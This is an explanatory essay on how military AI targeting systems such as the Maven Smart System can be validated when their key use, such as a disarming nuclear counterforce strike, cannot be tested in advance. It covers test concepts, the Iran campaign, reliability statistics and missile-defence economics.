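# Validating military AI for targeting when it cannot be tested in real use

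## What validation needs, and what is missing before a first real use

Militaries now use artificial intelligence to find targets in satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and to suggest how to strike them. Someone has to judge beforehand whether such a system works well enough to rely on. Testers can usually do this, with effort, by running the system on cases with known answers, counting the errors, fixing what they can and running it again. A few uses do not allow this. Suppose a system is used to locate every mobile missile launcher in a country. Its list may be right, but the only full test is to attack every location at once, and the attacker would discover a missed launcher when it fired.

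Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, raised a version of the problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast by asking whether a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would accept the claim or doubt the system.

The stakes come from nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Attacking a state that has this capability is close to suicidal. A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's weapons, here its nuclear forces, that aims to prevent or limit retaliation. Strategists call one that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". States guard against counterforce strikes by making their weapons hard to find or hard to destroy. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers.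 Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges, and move at night or under cloud. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what an attacker must do simultaneously, including destroying every submarine within minutes, destroying the mobile launchers, and stopping the opponent from launching on warning, which means firing back on sensor data before any warhead has landed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told the podcast that a single surviving submarine, with as many as 200 warheads, would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. By that standard, finding 95 of 100 launchers would be a failure, even though it would be an excellent result for most other purposes.

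### The vocabulary of testing, applied to one detector

One simple part of such a system is a detector, a program that marks any missile launchers in an overhead photograph. Developers build it by feeding it thousands of photographs in which people have already marked the launchers (the training data) and adjusting it until its marks match theirs. They then score the finished detector on other marked photographs that they kept back (the test data), because a program can do well on pictures it has already processed just by memorising them.

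Testers score the system's output against ground truth, meaning what was really there or what really happened. Often they have only an analyst's opinion of what the photograph shows. If a launcher is hidden under netting so well that the analyst misses it, the photograph enters the test set marked "no launcher", and a detector that also misses it is scored as correct. The test set therefore labels only the launchers that somebody has already found. This is a minor problem for most uses, but it almost completely undermines a claim to have found every launcher, since the launchers in dispute are the ones nobody has found.

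Verification means checking that a system was built to its specification. If the specification requires the detector to process a photograph in two seconds and to mark at least 90 per cent of the launchers in an agreed test set, engineers can verify both in an afternoon. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The user here is a commander in a crisis who needs to know where the launchers are now, whatever the weather or camouflage. A detector can pass verification but fail validation, because whoever wrote the specification had to guess what the commander would need.

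An operational test is a trial of a complete system, with its real users, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A test of the detector would include the satellites, the data links, the program, the analysts who accept or reject its marks, and the staff who assign weapons, while crews did their best to hide real trucks on a test range. Such a trial can expose faults that testing on photographs alone would miss, such as analysts who have stopped checking the marks or a picture that arrives an hour after the truck has left.

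Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study chapter for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in freezing weather. It also lists dirt on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape and updates to the sensor's software as possible causes.

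A good overall score can hide poor performance in a particular condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test set has 400 photographs with a launcher in them, 360 taken in dry weather and 40 in snow. The detector finds 350 of the launchers in dry weather and 24 of those in snow, for a total of 374 out of 400, or 93.5 per cent. If the crisis comes in January and there is snow in every picture, the expected rate is 24 in 40, or 60 per cent. The testers can estimate that rate only because they happened to include snow in the test set. They have no figure for a kind of camouflage that nobody has photographed. The commander cannot count on a warning either, because models cannot robustly detect that an input lies outside the range of their training data, according to the National Academies.

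Even a flawless test does not settle whether to use a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. It separates both from the decision to field a system, which weighs that judgement along with operational need, cost and schedule, and which someone outside the test organisation typically makes. The paper also explains that test evidence comes from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures, and that it supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches reality. The 93.5 per cent figure does not support such a claim because the test conditions did not match those of real use. It would be just as unreliable if the developers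 had retrained the detector after the test, because the fielded version would then differ from the tested one.

### AI in targeting in 2026

Real targeting systems combine detectors like these with many other components. The US military's main targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for picking objects out of drone video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

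Maven combines many streams of intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. The user can select one, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects through the same sensors. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 staff. This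 comparison mostly measures output per person, which can be high even when the targets are wrong.

Maven's largest use so far was in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. With its help, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before Maven. They struck 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). By then the Pentagon was also extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

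On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced a further step, Agent Network, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that works on a task over many steps and chooses which sources to query and which tools to use. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, are building Agent Network. The department said that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promised rigorous testing throughout.

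That promise may be hard to keep. Richard and colleagues, who take Agent Network as their opening case, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. For example, an agent that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody modifies it. They analysed methods and ran no trials of the network itself, but a defence intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the programme made a similar complaint in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, saying that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. There is also little public evidence of how well the network performs. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI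 and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee in May that the campaign in Iran was validating the approach "in real time" and that "the question now is not whether it works" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). This is fair in the everyday sense, because thousands of people relied on the system in a war and kept using it. Whether the campaign validated the system in the stricter sense depends on which outcomes anyone could observe, and for which use.

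### Four ways an outcome can be missing

Some events are too rare to supply enough data. Early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches by their heat, have recorded decades of test launches and space launches but never a large nuclear attack. Software that must tell such an attack from a false alarm therefore has many examples of false alarms to learn from and none of a real attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists this lack of training data among the technological barriers to trusting machines with nuclear decisions. When rarity is the only obstacle, pooling cases from several countries and many years can sometimes overcome it.

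Waiting does not help with an event that cannot be repeated. Winter-Levy's example is a cyberattack on an opponent's nuclear command network. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker can build a model of the network instead, but the model will be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which the opponent keeps very secret. The attacker would also learn little from a first attempt that could be used in a second, because once the defenders discover the malware they will fix the vulnerability it exploited, and the next attack will face a different network.

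Other attacks leave results that nobody can see. After five weeks of strikes on more than 12,300 targets in Iran, US intelligence assessed that roughly half of the country's missile launchers were intact, while Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20 to 25 per cent. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to definitions, because the Israeli count leaves out launchers that strikes had buried or shut inside tunnels, while the US count may include them. Whether a buried launcher still works cannot be seen from outside. The Pentagon instead cited a measurable result, a 90 per cent fall in Iranian missile attacks, but a launcher that has stopped firing may have been destroyed, buried or held back.

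The remaining case is an opponent who changes behaviour once the event begins. China and Russia can disperse their mobile launchers when they go on high alert, so a detector trained on years of peacetime images will have learned habits that the crews no longer follow. Lalwani also mentions other options, including netting, decoys (objects that look like real launchers to sensors) and attacks on the satellites. Two of the sources who spoke to Britzky and colleagues said that crews in Iran had some success in firing and then moving, which made their launchers difficult to track, and that US forces had met the same difficulty with the Houthis in Yemen. This is also distribution shift, but the opponent causes it deliberately and times it for when the detector is in use.

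A counterforce strike against a nuclear power has all four defects. No state has attempted one, and nobody could try it twice on the same arsenal. The attacker would learn whether the list of launchers was complete mainly by waiting to see whether retaliation came. The defender would begin to hide and scatter its forces at the first sign of trouble, perhaps well before the attack.

### Why thousands of strikes are not experience of a single one

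The 13,000 strikes showed that US staffs could use Maven to plan and order strikes at a remarkable pace. The campaign could also provide evidence for Stanley's claim that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours, because staffs were there to time it. But the number of strikes does not establish how accurate Maven was. It counts all targets struck, including mistakes such as a school in Minab on the first day, and excludes any targets the search missed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), and Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that the Pentagon gave no specific examples of what its AI tools had produced there.

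Many of the targets were also of a different kind. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count that includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. A factory does not move, and analysts may have known its location for years, so hitting it is weak evidence that the same software would spot a truck under a bridge at night.

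A campaign also gives the attacker more chances to hit what it missed. Maven can take in damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so a target that escapes on Monday can go back on the list for Tuesday. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opponent has 100 launchers and the attacker finds and destroys a fifth of the remainder each day. After one day 80 are left, after ten days about 11, and after 38 days practically none. The final record looks excellent even though the system missed four launchers in five on the first day, which is the only day a counterforce strike has.

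Iran's mobile launchers are the part of the campaign closest to the counterforce problem, and repeated attempts to destroy them fell short. By early May, US intelligence assessed that Iran still fielded about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The White House rejected the idea that Iran had recovered. Even if the assessment is right, it does not mean that the detection rate was 30 per cent. Commanders were short of bunker-busting bombs and chose to seal the entrances of many sites instead of destroying them, so launchers survived in places the United States had found, and Iran then had time to restore access. The launcher figure combines what the software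 found, what the bombs could reach and what Iran repaired, so it cannot measure any one of them. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to launch on warning, so the 38 days of strikes provided no practice against an opponent that might launch them.

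## Stating what the system must be shown to do

If experience cannot settle whether such a system works, the people judging it must first state what "works" means, and a percentage alone does not do that. On 21 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, advisers briefed President Kennedy on an air strike against the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The CIA director, John McCone (1962), wrote in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* that Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy they could not give absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability", but he did not record which outcome that probability referred to.

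A 90 per cent chance of success could apply to each launcher or to all of them together, and the difference is large. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* put the targets at 32 to 36 launchers on eight or nine known sites. If the aircraft had a 90 per cent chance against each of 36 launchers, and each result was independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them was about 2 per cent (0.9 to the power of 36). For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 36, the aircraft needed a chance of about 99.7 per cent against each one. The first reading fits better with the view of General Sweeney, who presented the plan. He was certain that the strike would be "successful", but thought it unlikely to destroy every known missile even under the best conditions. Under either reading, the figure left out any missiles that the United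 States had not found. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, the question answered with "90 percent" was about "the known targets".

### From "it works" to a claim

A usable claim about a launcher-finding system starts by stating the task in terms a tester could score, such as "reports each launcher's position to within 200 metres, no more than ten minutes after the satellite pass". "Finds the launchers" is too loose, because a launcher can drive away.

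The claim must also state the range of conditions it covers, called its operating envelope. These conditions include the satellites, the weather, the software version and what the opponent is doing. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale considers a peacetime strike "out of the blue" the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in known garrisons and the attacker has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. A claim limited to peacetime is much easier to support than one that also covers a crisis, but it no longer holds once the opponent is alarmed. McNamara and Taylor told Kennedy in 1962 that any warning would very possibly lead the opponent to move the missiles to unknown locations.

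The requirement also has to specify which kind of error matters more. A detector can miss a launcher or mistake a milk lorry for one. In a disarming strike, missing a launcher is disastrous, while a false detection wastes a warhead and kills whoever is near the lorry. In software that watches for incoming missiles, a false alarm could start a war. A single accuracy score that combines both kinds of error is of little use to a buyer of either system.

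The claim must include two numbers that are easily confused. One is the tolerated error rate, meaning how often the system may make the error that matters. The other is the required confidence, meaning how sure the testers must be that the true error rate is no worse than that. A detector that misses one launcher in ten over the long run would still get a perfect score on a ten-launcher test about a third of the time. A leader who hears "95 per cent" needs to ask whether it means the chance that the strike succeeds or the testers' confidence in their estimate.

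A complete claim, specific enough for a tester to try to refute, might read as follows (the figures are invented): "Against launchers in their peacetime garrisons, with these satellites and this software version, the system reports every position to within 200 metres and misses no more than one launcher in 2,000. The testers are 95 per cent confident of that rate."

### Claim, evidence and argument

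Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument, to link such a claim to test results. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify what must hold for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system, and the argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field. Confidence in a claim has no basis without evidence, and data collected without a claim to support satisfies a procedure but informs nobody. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case that has claims and evidence but no sound argument between them, because it looks finished.

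An old example is the US Air Force's testing of its Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s. It fired them west from California to the Marshall Islands and could measure how far each one landed from its aim point. In a war with the Soviet Union, the missiles would have flown over the North Pole, through different gravity, a different magnetic field and different weather. OSD Historical Office's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine* recounts that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told Congress in March 1974 that nobody could ever know how accurate the missiles would be in a war. He joked that the United States could conduct a devastating attack on Eniwetok, one of the islands near the end of the test range. The test evidence was good and the claim about wartime accuracy was clear, but Schlesinger doubted that the evidence could establish the claim.

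That gap was at least well defined. Gravity follows the same physics over the Arctic as over the Pacific, and engineers can measure it and correct for part of the difference. The gap is worse for a launcher-finding system, because developers test it on trucks that their own side has hidden, but in use it must find trucks that an opponent has hidden, perhaps by a method chosen because it is unfamiliar. No physical law lets developers use the test results to predict how well the system will find the opponent's trucks.

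AI agents add further gaps in the evidence. Richard and colleagues find that the documented testing record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think narrower claims could be supported if testing methods mature: that the system performs within a bounded mission envelope, that it reaches its answers by acceptable steps, that it obeys limits enforced by software as it runs, and that its results vary by a known amount when a task is repeated. Their review excludes classical machine learning, so it does not cover a simple detector on its own, but it would cover a network of agents that assembled a strike list. Narrowing the claim is good advice for most systems but helps less with a disarming strike, where a commander needs a broader claim than that the system finds every launcher parked in the open on a clear day.

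### When one miss is too many

The tolerable error rate per target depends on how many targets the system must succeed against together. If the chance of success against each target is *p*, and there are *n* independent targets, the chance of success against all of them is *pⁿ*. Even with a 99 per cent chance of success against each of 100 targets, the chance of success against all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the system would fail against at least one target nearly two times in three.

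For a 95 per cent chance of complete success across 100 targets, the probability of success on each target, *p*, must be the hundredth root of 0.95. This is about 99.95 per cent, or one failure in roughly 2,000.

| Success on each target | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average number surviving | Chance that five or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 | 6% |
| 97.4% | 7% | 2.6 | 95% |
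| 99% | 37% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | practically 100% |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 | practically 100% |

The allowed failure rate of one in 2,000 covers the whole attack, of which the software is only a part. The attacker must find the launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and then destroy it. If these three steps share the allowance equally, each may fail only about once in 6,000 attempts. Larger target sets require even lower failure rates. Pimpale mentions a secret US study from 1983 which indicated that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the failure rate per silo would have to be about one in 27,000. The attacker would not even have had to find the silos, because their locations were already known.

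All of this assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful for software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance that the opponent has a new kind of netting that hides all 100 launchers, and that the system otherwise finds every one. The success rate per launcher is still 99 per cent. The chance of complete success rises from 37 to 99 per cent, but when the strike fails, the attacker faces the entire force. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so the testers also have to find out whether misses come one at a time or all together, which is much harder to learn from a set of photographs.

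### The president's gamble

Lalwani imagines a president who hears a claim of complete certainty. No amount of evidence could support such a claim, because no finite number of tests can establish an error rate of zero. On 80,000 Hours, she objects that to be certain of every location, a state would also have to be certain that it had seen through every countermeasure. She cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve deception as well as detection. Even a president who believed the list of locations would have to be sure enough to act on it, using capabilities that nobody can test in advance. Winter-Levy adds that acting would mean launching hundreds and perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons on the strength of a belief, which he calls "a huge gamble".

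An attacker who hoped to make up for missed launchers with a cyberattack on the opponent's command network would be relying on a second untested capability. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the commander concludes that a strike has destroyed the country.

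The evidence gathered for the peacetime claim no longer applies in a crisis, because the launchers have left their garrisons and are outside the system's operating envelope. But a crisis is when a president is most tempted to strike first. A defender of the gamble could argue that leaders never have certainty and that waiting may be dangerous too. A president who expected an attack within hours might accept odds that would be mad on an ordinary day, and this is probably the most realistic route to a first strike.

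Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure if AI improves very fast. A state might suddenly get far more out of intelligence it already collects, and its rivals would not know to adapt because nothing visible would change. Lalwani says this could really change the strategic calculation. Winter-Levy still expects testing and changes in doctrine to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. He also notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive attack.

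### What most of an arsenal is worth

The argument so far counts a single surviving weapon as failure. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is similar: unless an attacker can be highly confident of destroying every weapon, the relative size of the surviving force hardly matters. Destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still leave enough to devastate the United States.

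The rival view, damage limitation, has long been US government policy, though it has less support among academics. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They argue that if war comes anyway, every warhead destroyed on the ground is one fewer that can reach its target, and that a planner who refuses to aim at the arsenal because the result would be imperfect is sacrificing millions of lives for a theory. They also argue that the capability helps before any war, because an opponent who believes the United States could limit the damage will take its threats more seriously. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the pair, found the first argument compelling and considers an attack with five weapons extremely different from one with 300.

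This greatly lowers the standard of proof. If the attacker can tolerate five survivors out of 100 independent targets, the system needs only about a 97.4 per cent success rate on each target to have a 95 per cent chance of staying within that limit, as the table shows. It can then fail once in 38 attempts instead of once in 2,000, and showing this takes far fewer tests.

This less strict view still requires an argument that test results will carry over to real use. The 97.4 per cent must hold for launchers that an alerted opponent is hiding, just as the 99.95 per cent had to. Shared failures also matter more under this view than under the stricter one, because its appeal depends entirely on keeping the number of survivors small. In the invented netting example, an attacker who planned for five survivors might face 100. The tolerated error also has to be counted in warheads rather than launchers,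 because five missed trucks carry five missiles between them, whereas one missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The testers cannot set the threshold themselves either. Winter-Levy calls the question of meaningful damage limitation political and thinks "unacceptable damage" is very difficult to define in advance, because it depends on the stakes and on the leader. Without a set limit, an engineer cannot say whether a result of 97.4 per cent is a pass.

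Deterrence requires only that the opponent believe the system works, so even a system that doesn't work can provide it. An opponent cannot easily disprove a capability that even its owner cannot test. The risk is that the owner's leaders also come to believe the system works.

### Buying tolerance for misses

In a March 1974 report reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schlesinger wrote that neither superpower had, or could hope to have, a disarming first strike. Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could change this by the mid-2030s. His June 2026 article for AI Frontiers bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country's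 missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

He expects the savings to come from intellectual labour. At two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A country that could automate most of this work might afford radar satellites that watch roads and oceans in all weather, underwater drones to follow submarines, and interceptors in huge numbers. Missile defence is central to the scheme because it "absorbs residuals", in Pimpale's phrase, so the strike can be less perfect if the defence is better.

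Suppose a strike misses one launcher in 44, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the interceptors miss one warhead in 44. If the two layers fail independently, only about one launcher in 2,000 gets a warhead through. Two layers that each work about 97.7 per cent of the time are then as effective as a single layer that works 99.95 per cent of the time.

Today's defences are nowhere near this. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each of 11 warheads would use up the stock and stop all 11 about 63 per cent of the time. He forecasts that AI could cut the price of each interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million. Firing ten at each of 100 warheads would then cost $3 billion, excluding silos and radars. If each shot were independent, this would stop all 100 about 97 per cent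 of the time.

Pimpale also proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion. This is far below the figure Winter-Levy quotes, a possible $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's total covers only building and launching the interceptors, and it assumes that launch costs fall from $1,600 a kilogram to $100 and that each interceptor costs about $100,000. At today's launch price and the cost of a comparable 1980s design, both of which he gives, the same fleet would cost between $250 billion and $310 billion, which a superpower might still be able to afford. He regards mass production as the largest technical uncertainty and accepts that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable.

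If he is right about the costs, some of the burden of proof moves from the launcher-finding system to the interceptors. This is a gain, because a military can fire interceptors at mock warheads over its own range, count the hits, fix the faults and try again, which it cannot do with a disarming strike. But the mock warheads carry decoys that the tester designed. Winter-Levy points out that algorithms for telling warheads from decoys need large and reliable data about an opponent's decoys, which the opponent has every incentive to obscure. Firing more interceptors does not solve this problem. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an unfamiliar decoy fools the software that all the interceptors share, the chance of stopping every warhead cannot exceed 95 per cent, however many interceptors the defender fires.

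Americans argued over the same difficulty in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars". In *SDI* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it against a Soviet attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. It also doubted that anyone could write the necessary software in the foreseeable future. The Los Angeles Times' editorial *Catastrophic Failure* added that the first time would also be the only time. Supporters disagreed, and the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* called it incorrect to say that no one could design software to manage such a battle. The programme ended in 1993 without a working shield, so neither side got evidence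 for its claim.

AI has since weakened the objection that nobody could write the code. This mostly helps with verification, since better programmers can more reliably build what is specified. Validation still depends on whether the specification covers the attack that actually occurs. The first full-scale trial would come only after the side with the shield had launched its own strike, counting on the shield to work, and the other side's surviving missiles were already in the air.

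### A smaller claim for the same software

A system can be very useful for another job, such as helping analysts search images, even if only a much weaker claim about it is true. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more satellite and other data than its analysts can digest, and that AI could dramatically reduce the area they need to search. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 images arrive each day, 50 of them show a launcher, and the analysts have time to view 1,000. If they choose at random, they will see about five of the 50. If a program ranks the images and puts 45 of the 50 in the top 1,000, it misses one in ten, but the analysts will see nine times as many images of launchers as they would by choosing at random.

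For a program that ranks satellite images for analysts, developers might need to show only that, on current images from the satellites in use, the top tenth of the queue contains at least 90 per cent of the launchers an analyst would recognise. The program only ranks the images, and a person still decides what each one shows. Supervisors can collect evidence while the program is in use by having someone read a random sample of the images it ranked low. If the share of launchers in the top tenth drops when it snows, they can send more images to the analysts until the developers retrain the program. Because the test takes place in use, little further argument is needed to show that its results apply there. The count still leaves out launchers that no analyst would recognise, but analysts would have missed those without the program too.

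With the same 90 per cent success rate on each target, a strike on 100 launchers would succeed completely about once in 38,000 attempts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* illustrates how the harm from overconfidence in a machine depends on its use. Trusting a pocket calculator too much does little harm when friends are splitting a restaurant bill, but trusting an algorithm trained on too little data to watch for missile launches could do a great deal. The article describes "hype periods", usually early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. It also reports that the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military, which is some evidence that officers ask for more proof when more is at stake.

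But they may not notice when the use changes. Analysts could work happily with the ranking program for a year, entering the launchers they found in a database. If planners later drew a strike list from that database, they would have a year of good reports about the program, but the list would omit the one launcher in ten that the program had ranked too low for anyone to look at.

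## How much a run of successful tests can prove

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 of an enemy's launchers, an attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one. If testers repeatedly hid a truck for the system to find, and it never missed, they would still have to work out how many successes in a row would justify claiming a 99.95 per cent success rate.

### Counting clean tests

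The standard method is to reject any success rate that would have given an unbroken run of passes less than a 5 per cent chance. By convention, testers say they have ruled out such rates with 95 per cent confidence. If the true success rate is *r* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *rⁿ*. A system that finds nine trucks in ten, for example, will pass 29 tests in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a success rate of *r*, testers need the smallest *n* for which *rⁿ* is below 0.05, which is roughly three divided by the tolerated failure rate (1 − *r*).

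| Success rate to be shown | What it achieves against 100 launchers | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 10 survive on average | 29 |
| 97.4% | 95% chance that five or fewer survive | 114 |
| 99% | 37% chance that none survives | 299 |
| 99.95% | 95% chance that none survives | about 5,840 |

The damage-limitation view therefore requires about one-fiftieth as many tests as the view that one survivor is too many. Under the stricter view, each target on the list adds about 58 tests, so an attack on the 1,398 Soviet silos in the 1983 study would have needed more than 81,000. If the system fails once, the testers need about 9,250 tests in total, instead of 5,840, to support the same claim.

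### Why a Bayesian needs only 1,899

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which is the tester's view before the tests of how likely each possible success rate is, and updates it as results come in. The simplest prior is uniform, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the updated belief in each rate *r* is proportional to *rⁿ*. The chance that the next 100 tests all succeed is *r*¹⁰⁰, and averaging this over the updated belief gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 101), which reaches 95 per cent after 1,899 successful tests.

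That is less than a third of 5,840, mainly because it is based on the chance that the next 100 attempts all succeed, while 5,840 is based on confidence in the success rate itself. A system somewhat below the required rate will still succeed 100 times in a row fairly often. After 1,899 clean tests, a tester with a uniform prior should be only about 62 per cent sure that the true rate reaches 99.95 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the rate, this tester would also need about 5,840 tests.

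For a president deciding on one strike, the chance that this strike succeeds is arguably the more relevant figure, but it depends on the prior. Both counts assume that every test has the same chance of success, that the tests are independent, and that the real targets resemble the test targets.

### The results of 1993

Engineers reached the limits of this arithmetic while trying to certify computers that fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

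Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for some period without failing, and the tester had no earlier reason to trust it, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. A tester who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed the claim before testing.

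They also looked for other grounds for such a belief, but found little. By the same Bayesian reasoning, a developer whose last ten products all met their targets has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the next one, which is far too low to support such a belief. Finding and fixing faults helps at first, but progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause one. In test data from one command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, but the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

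Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft standard takes about 16 days.

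Testing of a launcher-finding program is limited by the shortage of realistically hidden launchers whose positions the testers know. At a tenth of a second each, the program could process 5,840 photographs in about ten minutes, but somebody must also know the right answer for each photograph. Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes much longer than running the program.

### Being pessimistic about the prior

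Although the uniform prior seems modest, giving an untested system only one chance in 101 of finding 100 launchers out of 100, few testers could defend in detail the way it spreads belief evenly over every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions. Testers state only how likely the failure rate is to fall within a few broad bands, and the method finds the distribution of belief within those bands that is least favourable to the system.

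In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared the two approaches on claims that need 4,602 failure-free tests under a uniform prior. One claim was that the system had a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure. They kept the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three bands of failure rates and assumed the worst case for everything else. The required number of tests rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and on where they set the boundary between two of the bands.

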